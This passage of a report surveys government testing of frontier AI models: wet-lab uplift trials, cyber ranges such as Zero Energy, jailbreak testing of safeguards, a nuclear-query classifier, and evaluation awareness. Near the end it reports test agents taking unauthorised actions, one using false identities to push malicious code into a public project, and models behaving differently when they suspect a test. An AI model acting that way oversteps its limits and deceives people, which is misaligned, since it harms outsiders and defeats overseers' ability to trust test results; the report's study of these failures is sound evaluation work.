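Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The uplift was −1.4 percentage points, or a success-rate ratio of 0.79. The uncertainty interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have greatly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

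The group with models did better on other measures. In the cell task, 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those who succeeded with a model did so about six days sooner on average. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models did better on 21 of them. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

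So few people finished that the trial, at its size, had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its organisers had planned for far higher rates, with 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group finishing. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, had surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Their forecasts of 12% and 27% were also far too high.

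Active Site's trial would probably have detected a very large effect, such as a rise from 5% to 20%. A government could reasonably conclude from it that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but not that they made no difference. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, Active Site would have needed about 860 people at 156 hours each, or about 134,000 hours of paid laboratory time.

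The organisers also made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials and simplifying the DNA task. But the trial was harder in other ways, because a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and get help from other people.

UK AISI has also run laboratory studies and draws a more worrying conclusion. It reports, without giving figures, that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. In the Active Site trial, heavier use did not predict success at the cell task. Even a link between use and success would be weak evidence that the model helped, because determined participants will probably both ask more questions and try harder.

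### Why high scores did not lead to success in the laboratory

After the Active Site trial, many people blamed a lack of tacit knowledge, saying the models had given good advice that untrained participants couldn't carry out. This explanation has some merit, since both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model, and videos are good at showing how to hold a flask or what healthy cells look like.

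*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) identified a second cause. Working with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans compared participants' conversations with the models against the laboratory notebooks. The DNA task began with choosing the right pieces from a collection, a step done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them made the right product, which suggested that hands-on skill was the obstacle.

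But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. On the new count, only 29 people had the right pieces and the right method for their last attempt. Counting only those 29 raises the laboratory success rate from 21% to 41%. The true rate for the whole group might be lower than 41%, because people who got the computer step right may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, much of the failure began before the laboratory work, partly because the models gave bad advice.

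In UK AISI's earlier plasmid test, models had also struggled to put DNA sequences together correctly, so not all of the cheap tests were misleading. The impressive scores came from questions and troubleshooting, while the trial depended on a task that models were still bad at. An agency that looks only at average scores can miss one weak step that holds up a whole project.

The number of steps matters too. Suppose a novice has a 40% chance of completing each of three independent steps. The chance of finishing all three is 0.4³, or 6.4%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 50%, the overall chance nearly doubles to 12.5%, but a trial the size of Active Site's would miss that increase more often than not. A model can therefore help at every step without the trial showing a clear difference in how many novices finish.

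How much a model helps also depends on the user. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the details that matter, whereas a novice may leave out a crucial detail and then be unable to tell that the answer is wrong. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, although image reading was one of the models' newer strengths. Participants' belief that the models were helping also fell between the second week and the eighth. Hong and colleagues accept that benchmarks may overstate the help an untrained person gets, and that their own trial may understate the help a practised user could get.

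Finally, the trial is old for this field. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly written prompts much better than the mid-2025 models did. They expect a new trial could find greater uplift. Their evidence comes from computer-based tests, so it can't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a laboratory, but it is a good reason not to treat the 2025 result as reassurance about models on sale now.

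During the trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and participants could switch to them. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who work on human trials of AI and describes some of the remedies they are developing. These include shared libraries of standard tasks and testing systems with recorded versions, which would make trials easier to compare.

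Trials like these are too slow to guide a decision about next week's release, but agencies can use them to calibrate their cheaper tests. If a trial shows which test scores correlate with success in the lab, testers can track those scores in each new model and repeat the trial when they change sharply. Smaller trials already influence decisions. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own trials with novices contributed to its decision to use stricter protections for Claude Opus 4.

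### When the test is itself sensitive

A realistic question about making a weapon, together with its correct answer, is advice on making one, so a better test would be more useful to the people it is meant to guard against. UK AISI therefore withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. Active Site asked an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts to assess the risks of publishing its results, and the board authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, each had a representative on the board, although Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design.

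Another reason Scale kept DualChem's data private was to keep the questions out of models' training. People can also cheat with published questions. In the computer trial, a few participants found the questions from two public benchmarks online, and the researchers stopped using one of them early.

Keeping a question set classified means that outsiders can't check it. *SciHazard* could criticise WMDP for testing recall because WMDP is public. Only a small group can make the same complaint about a classified set, or point out that one of its "correct" answers is wrong. An agency can reduce the problem by publishing everything except the questions: how many there are, what form they take, how human experts scored, and how it checked the marking. UK AISI does much of this for its biology and chemistry sets. An outside judgement of whether the questions are the right ones would still require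 cleared reviewers from outside the agency.

This problem is harder to solve in laboratory trials. The Los Alamos researchers want detailed records of where novices get stuck and how a model helps them continue, partly because such records show where a developer could add controls. The same records would show an attacker which obstacles matter most and which ones a model can already remove.

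## Testing for hacking ability

Testers can measure hacking more directly than work on biological weapons, for which they need to find a harmless procedure that requires the same skills. To test hacking, they can build a copy of a company's network, have a model attack it and record how far it gets. UK AISI has made its tests progressively harder since 2023, and models have caught up each time. In April 2026 the best model took over the institute's simulated company network in three of ten attempts. On December 1 the institute reported that two newer models had broken into a better-protected network in every run they completed.

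### Challenges, ranges and real software

The simplest test is an isolated challenge in the "capture the flag" format. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately weak system, and the model scores by retrieving it. UK AISI grades its challenges by the skill they require. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

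A flag is either right or wrong, so software can mark the answers. But a model can sometimes get the flag without solving the challenge. NIST reports that when CAISI read the records of its runs on Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges, it found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had used an answer from the internet. Another limitation is that each challenge tests one skill by itself, while a real attacker has to combine many.

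A cyber range tests whether a model can combine different hacking skills. It is a simulated network of machines that the model has to attack in a long sequence of steps. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Testers record how many steps the model completes and whether it takes over the whole network.

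A small gain in reliability can greatly increase the number of complete takeovers. Suppose a model gets through each of the 32 steps 96% of the time and can't recover from a failure. It will finish 0.96³², or about 27%, of its runs. If it improves to 99% per step, it will finish about 72%. This calculation is simplified, since real steps vary in difficulty and models can retry them. For models that rarely finish, the average number of steps completed is a better measure of progress.

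Other tests use flaws in real software. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and testers record which milestones it reaches on the way to full control. In July 2026 the most capable models reached the last milestone on about 20 of the 41 flaws, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

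OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since achieved a perfect score. OpenAI then rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, and the model scored 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, but the model may also have learned about the older ones in training, since people publish descriptions and fixes once a flaw is known.

The hardest ability to score is finding "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra found two zero-days by itself during a test on recently disclosed flaws. Testers can count and verify the flaws a model finds, but they can't calculate the share it missed, because nobody knows how many the software contains. They also can't repeat the search under the same conditions once the maker has fixed the flaws.

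### What goes into a score

A hacking score measures a model together with its tools, its budget and the number of attempts it had. UK AISI uses fairly simple scaffolding and acknowledges that stronger scaffolding would improve results. Testers usually switch off the developer's safeguards against hacking.

The budget is a limit on tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for its easier challenges, up to 50 million for the harder ones and 100 million for its ranges. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached 100 million, so the institute thinks it would have gone further with a larger budget.

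A low token limit can hide an ability completely. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes six challenges that would each take a human expert more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. When the institute removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth every time.

UK AISI keeps the low limit for one purpose, which is comparing models over time. It estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. If horizons double every *d* months, they grow in a year by a factor of

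2^(12/*d*).

In November 2025 the institute estimated the doubling time, *d*, at eight months, or growth of 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, or 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but the institute couldn't measure precisely how much better because its challenges were too short. The longest takes a human 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six long challenges every time, even with the low limit. The human times are also uncertain, since the institute timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest.

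The number of attempts matters because an attacker may need to succeed only once. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts therefore has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one less likely to succeed.

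Small numbers of attempts also make comparisons unreliable. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. Even twelve successes in twelve attempts don't prove that a model never fails, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would get that result about one time in 20.

### From Mythos to Zero Energy

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. Mythos Preview couldn't finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a site with industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the site's ordinary office systems, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack the industrial ones.

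UK AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished both ranges. The table gives the institute's published results for complete takeovers.

| Model | Range | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
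| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, because the newer version would do at least that much better by chance nearly one time in five. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, is stronger evidence. Developers can evidently make a model better at hacking without giving it a new name, and an agency that tested only the first version would have missed the change.

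Some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. UK AISI's results on The Last Ones are consistent with that comparison. They show that Anthropic's lead over its rivals was short, but the ability was no less real, since two companies had now reached it.

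CAISI has published less about American models. The public list of its 2026 evaluations on NIST's website includes several Chinese models but no separate report on Mythos. The closest equivalent is its joint assessment with UK AISI in July, which used unnamed leading American models as a comparison. Those American models completed an average of 28.5 steps of The Last Ones. By then, four publicly released closed-weight models had finished the range, and the best two had done so in six and seven of ten attempts. A Chinese open-weight model had finished it once.

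CAISI also combines results from different benchmarks into one scale, using a method based on item response theory. Educational testers use this theory to estimate a student's ability and the difficulty of each question together. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with a 50% chance would then have a 91% chance. The scale lets CAISI compare models that took different tests, but it doesn't show whether a model is good at everything or excels at a single skill.

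Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest range, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The builders of earlier ranges deliberately left a route for the model to find, but according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route.

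UK AISI had expected the range to last much longer as a test. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models tested their own theories about the network and made their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

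### How a range differs from a defended network

Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team monitoring it. In a well-run company, a security team would investigate alarms and might shut the attacker out within the 15 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes further limits of the test. The range is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so the model had fewer ways in but also less to search. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than UK AISI had intended. They still had no passwords, but the institute accepts that they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would.

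Because of this last flaw, Zero Energy mainly tested the ability to move through a network, which is a separate problem from getting into one. UK AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports average scores of 100% on individual tasks in attacking networks and exploiting flaws. On evasion tasks the model scored only 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If models have improved this little at staying unnoticed, live defenders might stop many attacks that succeed on a range without them. UK AISI's ranges can't settle this until they include defenders, which the institute has been planning to add since April.

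The two evaluators also seem to disagree about "hardened" (well-protected) targets. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while UK AISI considers that Zero Energy supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without help, or that can devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. Both evaluators may be right about the targets they used, but they would then be applying "hardened" differently, and OpenAI's highest threshold depends on that word.

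A range can also be harder to attack than a real network. Many organisations have weaker security than Zero Energy and no team on duty at night. A range with no defenders probably overstates the danger to a large bank, but it may be quite realistic for a small hospital. The NCSC's response to the result, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), describes the change in risk as affecting all organisations.

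### What defenders gain

Defenders have to find a program's flaws before they can repair them, which is much of the same work attackers do. A model that is good at attack is therefore useful for defence, and vice versa. In November 2026 NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had repaired more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne credited AI with speeding up both the discovery and the repair of flaws.

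AI may help attackers more than defenders. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little when an automated attempt fails, whereas a hospital may have to cancel operations if its automated defence shuts down the wrong system. A security fix also protects only the organisations that install it.

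The order of access therefore matters. If software makers and infrastructure companies get a model a few weeks before everyone else, they can use it to fix flaws that attackers would later find with the same model. This is the reasoning behind trusted partners under Executive Order 14409. A high score on a hacking test is a good argument for such a head start, but how long it should be depends on how fast people can write, check and install repairs, which the score doesn't measure.

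### The classified benchmark

The purpose of the American government's classified benchmark is public, but no public document describes its tasks. They could be isolated challenges, ranges, searches for unknown flaws or some mixture. The token budget, the number of attempts, the threshold and whether the tests include defenders are also unknown. An outsider who learned that a model had scored below the threshold would still not know what it had failed to do. GPT-5.5's result on the sixth long challenge shows that the same model could fall on either side of a threshold depending on its token budget.

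Secrecy keeps the tasks out of models' training data. It also has two benefits specific to hacking tests. If published, a test based on the NSA's own experience might reveal which defences the agency knows how to defeat, or describe flaws that nobody has repaired. Foreign intelligence services could also use a published ranking of the most dangerous models to choose which one to steal.

The drawback, as with classified biology questions, is that outsiders can't check the tests. UK AISI disclosed the set-up error in Zero Energy, so readers can take it into account when they interpret the result. They couldn't take into account an error by the NSA's testers.

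A classified test can also become too easy without outsiders noticing. Zero Energy took five months to build, and models solved it the first time the institute used it. The American benchmark was finished four months before that result. If its hardest tasks are about as difficult as Zero Energy, it may no longer distinguish very capable models from even more capable ones.

Secrecy is much harder to justify for the test conditions than for the tasks. The government could publish the type of test, the token budget and the number of attempts without helping an attacker much. UK AISI already publishes these details for its own ranges.

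### When a test reaches real systems

Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Martin reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. A model with a goal and a connection to the outside world could do this without extraordinary skill because other people's systems were poorly secured.

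UK AISI's own incident in July is the best documented. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two ranges in 122 runs with seven models, and agents took 19 unauthorised actions across ten of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused it. The institute has found no resulting harm, but it admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

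UK AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. The institute also hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task without going beyond their limits. Agents also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were correct, so the mistake doesn't explain every case. The institute can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or whether they thought those people were part of the exercise.

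Detection was slow for a similar reason. The activity began on July 25, but no alarm came until July 28, and it came from general security monitoring because nobody had built a system to watch the test as it ran. The institute's staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm. UK AISI now requires testers to justify internet access, and it switched access off for Zero Energy. Switching it off makes the test safer but a little less realistic, because real attackers can go online.

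In October CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance recommending ten practices for organisations that train or test capable agents with little human supervision. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. The definition excludes actions an outsider tricks the agent into taking, because the agent was following somebody's instruction. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident but didn't.

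| Stage | What testers should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitoring itself |
| Respond | Collect and keep evidence; stop the activity |
| Recover | Confirm and strengthen containment before restarting |
| Report | Work with those affected; notify the government; share information publicly |

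The advice on technical controls is the most specific. Testers should give an agent only the access its task requires, tell it clearly what is out of bounds, limit its network connections to an approved list, and route all traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also discard each computer after one test and let agents communicate only through intended channels. That last measure addresses a problem in both UK AISI's incident and OpenAI's earlier one, where agents left messages that other agents used.

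The agencies also advise testers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. This is probably their most useful advice, because even more careful testers will make some mistakes. Both of UK AISI's 2026 set-up errors were ordinary human ones. Testers who expect mistakes can add a second barrier, such as the approved list of connections, that still works when the first one fails.

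The agencies advise testers to try to defeat their own controls, using both people and AI, before relying on them. Because an AI agent that attacks the controls might itself go too far, the agencies limit this use of AI to cases where such actions couldn't harm critical systems.

Organisations also need drills, a way for outsiders to report problems, and criteria for judging an incident's severity. The agencies have left a common severity scale for future work, so each organisation still sets its own. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST also plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents, and the remaining tasks include collecting evidence and sharing incident information.

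## Testing safeguards, and whether models behave differently when tested

The biology and hacking tests mostly ran with the models' protections off. In a safeguard evaluation, testers leave the protections on and try to get past them. These include the model's training to refuse, separate classifiers that screen messages, and monitoring that can lead to an account ban. UK AISI has found a way past every system it has tested, so the informative result is how much work that took.

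A further problem with testing a model's own conduct is that recent models often infer that they are probably being tested, and may then act differently than they would with a customer.

### From agreed limits to a second attempt

The developer and the testers first have to agree on what the protections should block. "Help with biological weapons" is too vague, since a question about growing a virus may come from a vaccine researcher. If they haven't settled such cases, a tester can report getting past the protections and the developer can reply that the answer was allowed. For this reason, Anthropic gave government testers its detailed content rules, including specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers.

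They then decide what access testers will get and how long they will have. A tester who knows how the defences work finds faults faster than an outsider, so the result means little without a record of what the tester knew and which defences were running.

During the attack, the testers record the hours they spend, the skill they need and the number of alarms they set off. They mainly look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method that defeats the protections for many different requests, because a trick that works for one question gives an attacker very little. The testers report what they find, the developer fixes it, and the testers try again, because a hasty fix may stop only the exact attack in the report and leave similar attacks working.

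### Why testers count hours

All the systems UK AISI had tested were still vulnerable to some kind of bypass, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025. But the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. A pass-or-fail test would have missed this improvement because it would have given every system the same mark.

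A verdict of "secure" also depends on when the testers stop. Suppose they find jailbreaks at a constant average rate and need *m* hours on average. The chance that they find one within *t* hours is

1 − e^(−*t*/*m*).

In an invented example, *m* is 10 minutes for an old system and 400 minutes for a new one. A two-hour test would almost certainly break the old system but would break the new one only 26% of the time. A 40-hour test would almost certainly break both. An agency could therefore pass or fail the new system just by choosing the length of the test.

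The same formula applies when testers find nothing. If they fail for *T* hours, they can be 95% confident that the average time needed is at least about *T*/3, so 60 hours without success support a claim of only about 20 hours. Testers learn as they go and run out of ideas, so their success rate isn't constant, but the calculation shows roughly how little a short, unsuccessful test proves.

Measuring safeguards by the hours needed to break them also has weaknesses. One person can find a jailbreak and post it online, after which everyone else needs only minutes. A thousand hobbyists who each try for an evening also put in more hours than any government team. UK AISI has introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so future reports may have to include the computing used as well as experts' time.

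### The joint work of 2025

The fullest public accounts of government safeguard testing appeared on September 12, 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described a series of tests by CAISI and UK AISI.

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online, and the August release of GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without some of their protections, and the internal reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off its system for banning accounts so that it wouldn't lock the testers out. The two teams met about once a week. The institute probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute probed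 it again.

This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI says it triaged them and that some led to changes in the product's engineering, some to better enforcement of existing rules, and some to further training of the classifiers. CEPA's claim that OpenAI fixed every flaw before GPT-5's release goes further than OpenAI's own account.

OpenAI reports that, in UK AISI's view, the protections became substantially stronger. Near the end of testing, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off many alarms while developing it. On the public version, those alarms would probably have got an attacker banned before they finished. Alarms are therefore a useful second measure of effort. If each attempt has a 1% chance of leading to a ban, an attacker who needs 300 attempts has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of finishing without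 one. A patient attacker could open new accounts, though, so bans mainly add delay and expense and don't guarantee that the attacker is stopped.

CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent. It found two new flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless because other defences blocked them, but when it combined them with an attack on the AI model, it succeeded about half the time. A team that tested only the software, or only the model, would probably have rated both flaws as harmless. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

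Anthropic had US CAISI and UK AISI test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that detect and block jailbreaks, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than patch the one attack, because it decided that the design allowed a whole class of similar ones. The testers had access to unprotected models, partly protected ones and the full product, so they could develop an attack against weak defences and then adapt it to stronger ones. They could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked, and were in daily contact with Anthropic's staff during critical phases.

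This access makes the tests efficient, but it also makes the results harder to translate into real risk. Outside attackers can't see the classifier's scores, so they would probably need more hours than the government testers did. Anthropic therefore treats expert teams as a complement to public bug bounties, in which a company pays anyone who reports a flaw. Bounties bring in many varied reports, while experts find subtle flaws that take months of familiarity with the system to spot.

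Both agencies left most of the detail to the companies. NIST directed readers to the companies' posts, and so did UK AISI. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the work is meant to inform governments about risk and help developers improve their defences. A developer that writes the public account of its own test can choose what to leave out. Neither company published the number of expert hours per jailbreak, which would have let readers compare the two companies. NIST's list of CAISI's publications includes no later joint safeguard test with either company, so the 40-fold figure from December 2025 is the closest to a newer public result.

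### A classifier for nuclear-weapons queries

In these tests, the agencies looked for faults in tools that the companies had built. For nuclear weapons, a US agency helped build the tool. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which NSM-25 later assigned to test models for nuclear risks, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The pilot later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

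After a year of this, the NNSA and Anthropic started work on a classifier to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA knows which questions suggest that someone is working on a weapon, but it couldn't share much of that knowledge because it is classified. Anthropic had real conversations to learn from, but couldn't show them to the NNSA because it had to protect its users' privacy.

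Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how the company and the NNSA got round this. NNSA staff used what they had learned from red-teaming to write a list of risk indicators at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic. Such a list can identify a topic as a warning sign without revealing why it is one. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier that works in real time, much as a spam filter sorts email. They then used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial test conversations, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the classifier on these and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. They repeated this cycle to improve the classifier's precision.

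In the preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These figures also reveal the mix of the test. If a share *h* of the prompts were harmful, then

0.948*h* + (1 − *h*) = 0.962,

which gives *h* ≈ 0.73. Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were about weapons, whereas in real use almost nobody asks such things. With about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and zero false alarms in 80 is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%.

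Even a much lower false-positive rate would matter at scale. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of 100,000 nuclear conversations are worrying and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would catch about 95 of the 100 but also flag 999 harmless conversations, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

Anthropic ran its nuclear weapons classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second process, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This was a fairer test than the artificial prompts, although people trying to sound dangerous may be easier to catch than a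 careful engineer. Anthropic judges that the classifier performs well on real traffic but gives no error rates for that traffic.

The NNSA's indicators guided the classifier and the NNSA's examples shaped the test, so a warning sign missing from the agency's list was probably missing from both, and more test prompts won't fix that. Any indicator too secret to share would also be missing. Still, a company without security clearances got a working filter based on classified expertise, and Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. The same arrangement might work for biological weapons if an agency were responsible for writing the list of indicators.

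### When the model suspects a test

A simple filter like the nuclear classifier scores a message the same way whoever sent it, but a model that can reason about its situation may be less consistent. On December 2, 2026, UK AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its pre-deployment tests. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

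The 96% figure doesn't measure deception, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and dismiss the idea, or believe it and act no differently. The figure also can't be combined with similar-looking ones to show a trend. Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, but the tests and the methods of detecting suspicion were different.

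cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines a stricter measure from Anthropic's own report on Mythos 5.2. There an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. It was in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is a good one, because a reader who wants to correct the test results needs both.

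Test results are weaker evidence if the model might behave better when it suspects a test. Suppose testers run 1,000 trials and never see the model misbehave. If the trials represent real use, the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 are safe to count, and with so few trials the testers can't rule out a rate of 7%. Even those 40 may mislead, since they might be the easiest cases, where the model wasn't suspicious because nothing important was at stake.

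Suspicion doesn't spoil every result equally.

| Result | How suspicion could have affected it | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model completes a dangerous task honestly | It can't pretend to have an ability it lacks | Strong |
| Model fails a dangerous task | It may have held back | Weak unless testers check for this |
| Model misbehaves | It may have thought nobody real would suffer | Still a warning |
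| Model behaves well | It may have behaved well for the testers | Weak |

This problem affects reassuring results most. The hacking results are fairly safe from it, since a model that takes over a network has shown that it can do so.

UK AISI's incident of July 2026 is the strongest reason to take misbehaviour seriously even when the model thinks the situation is artificial. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated people. In the original incident, the people were real. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said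 that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, regardless of what the model wrote about being in a simulation.

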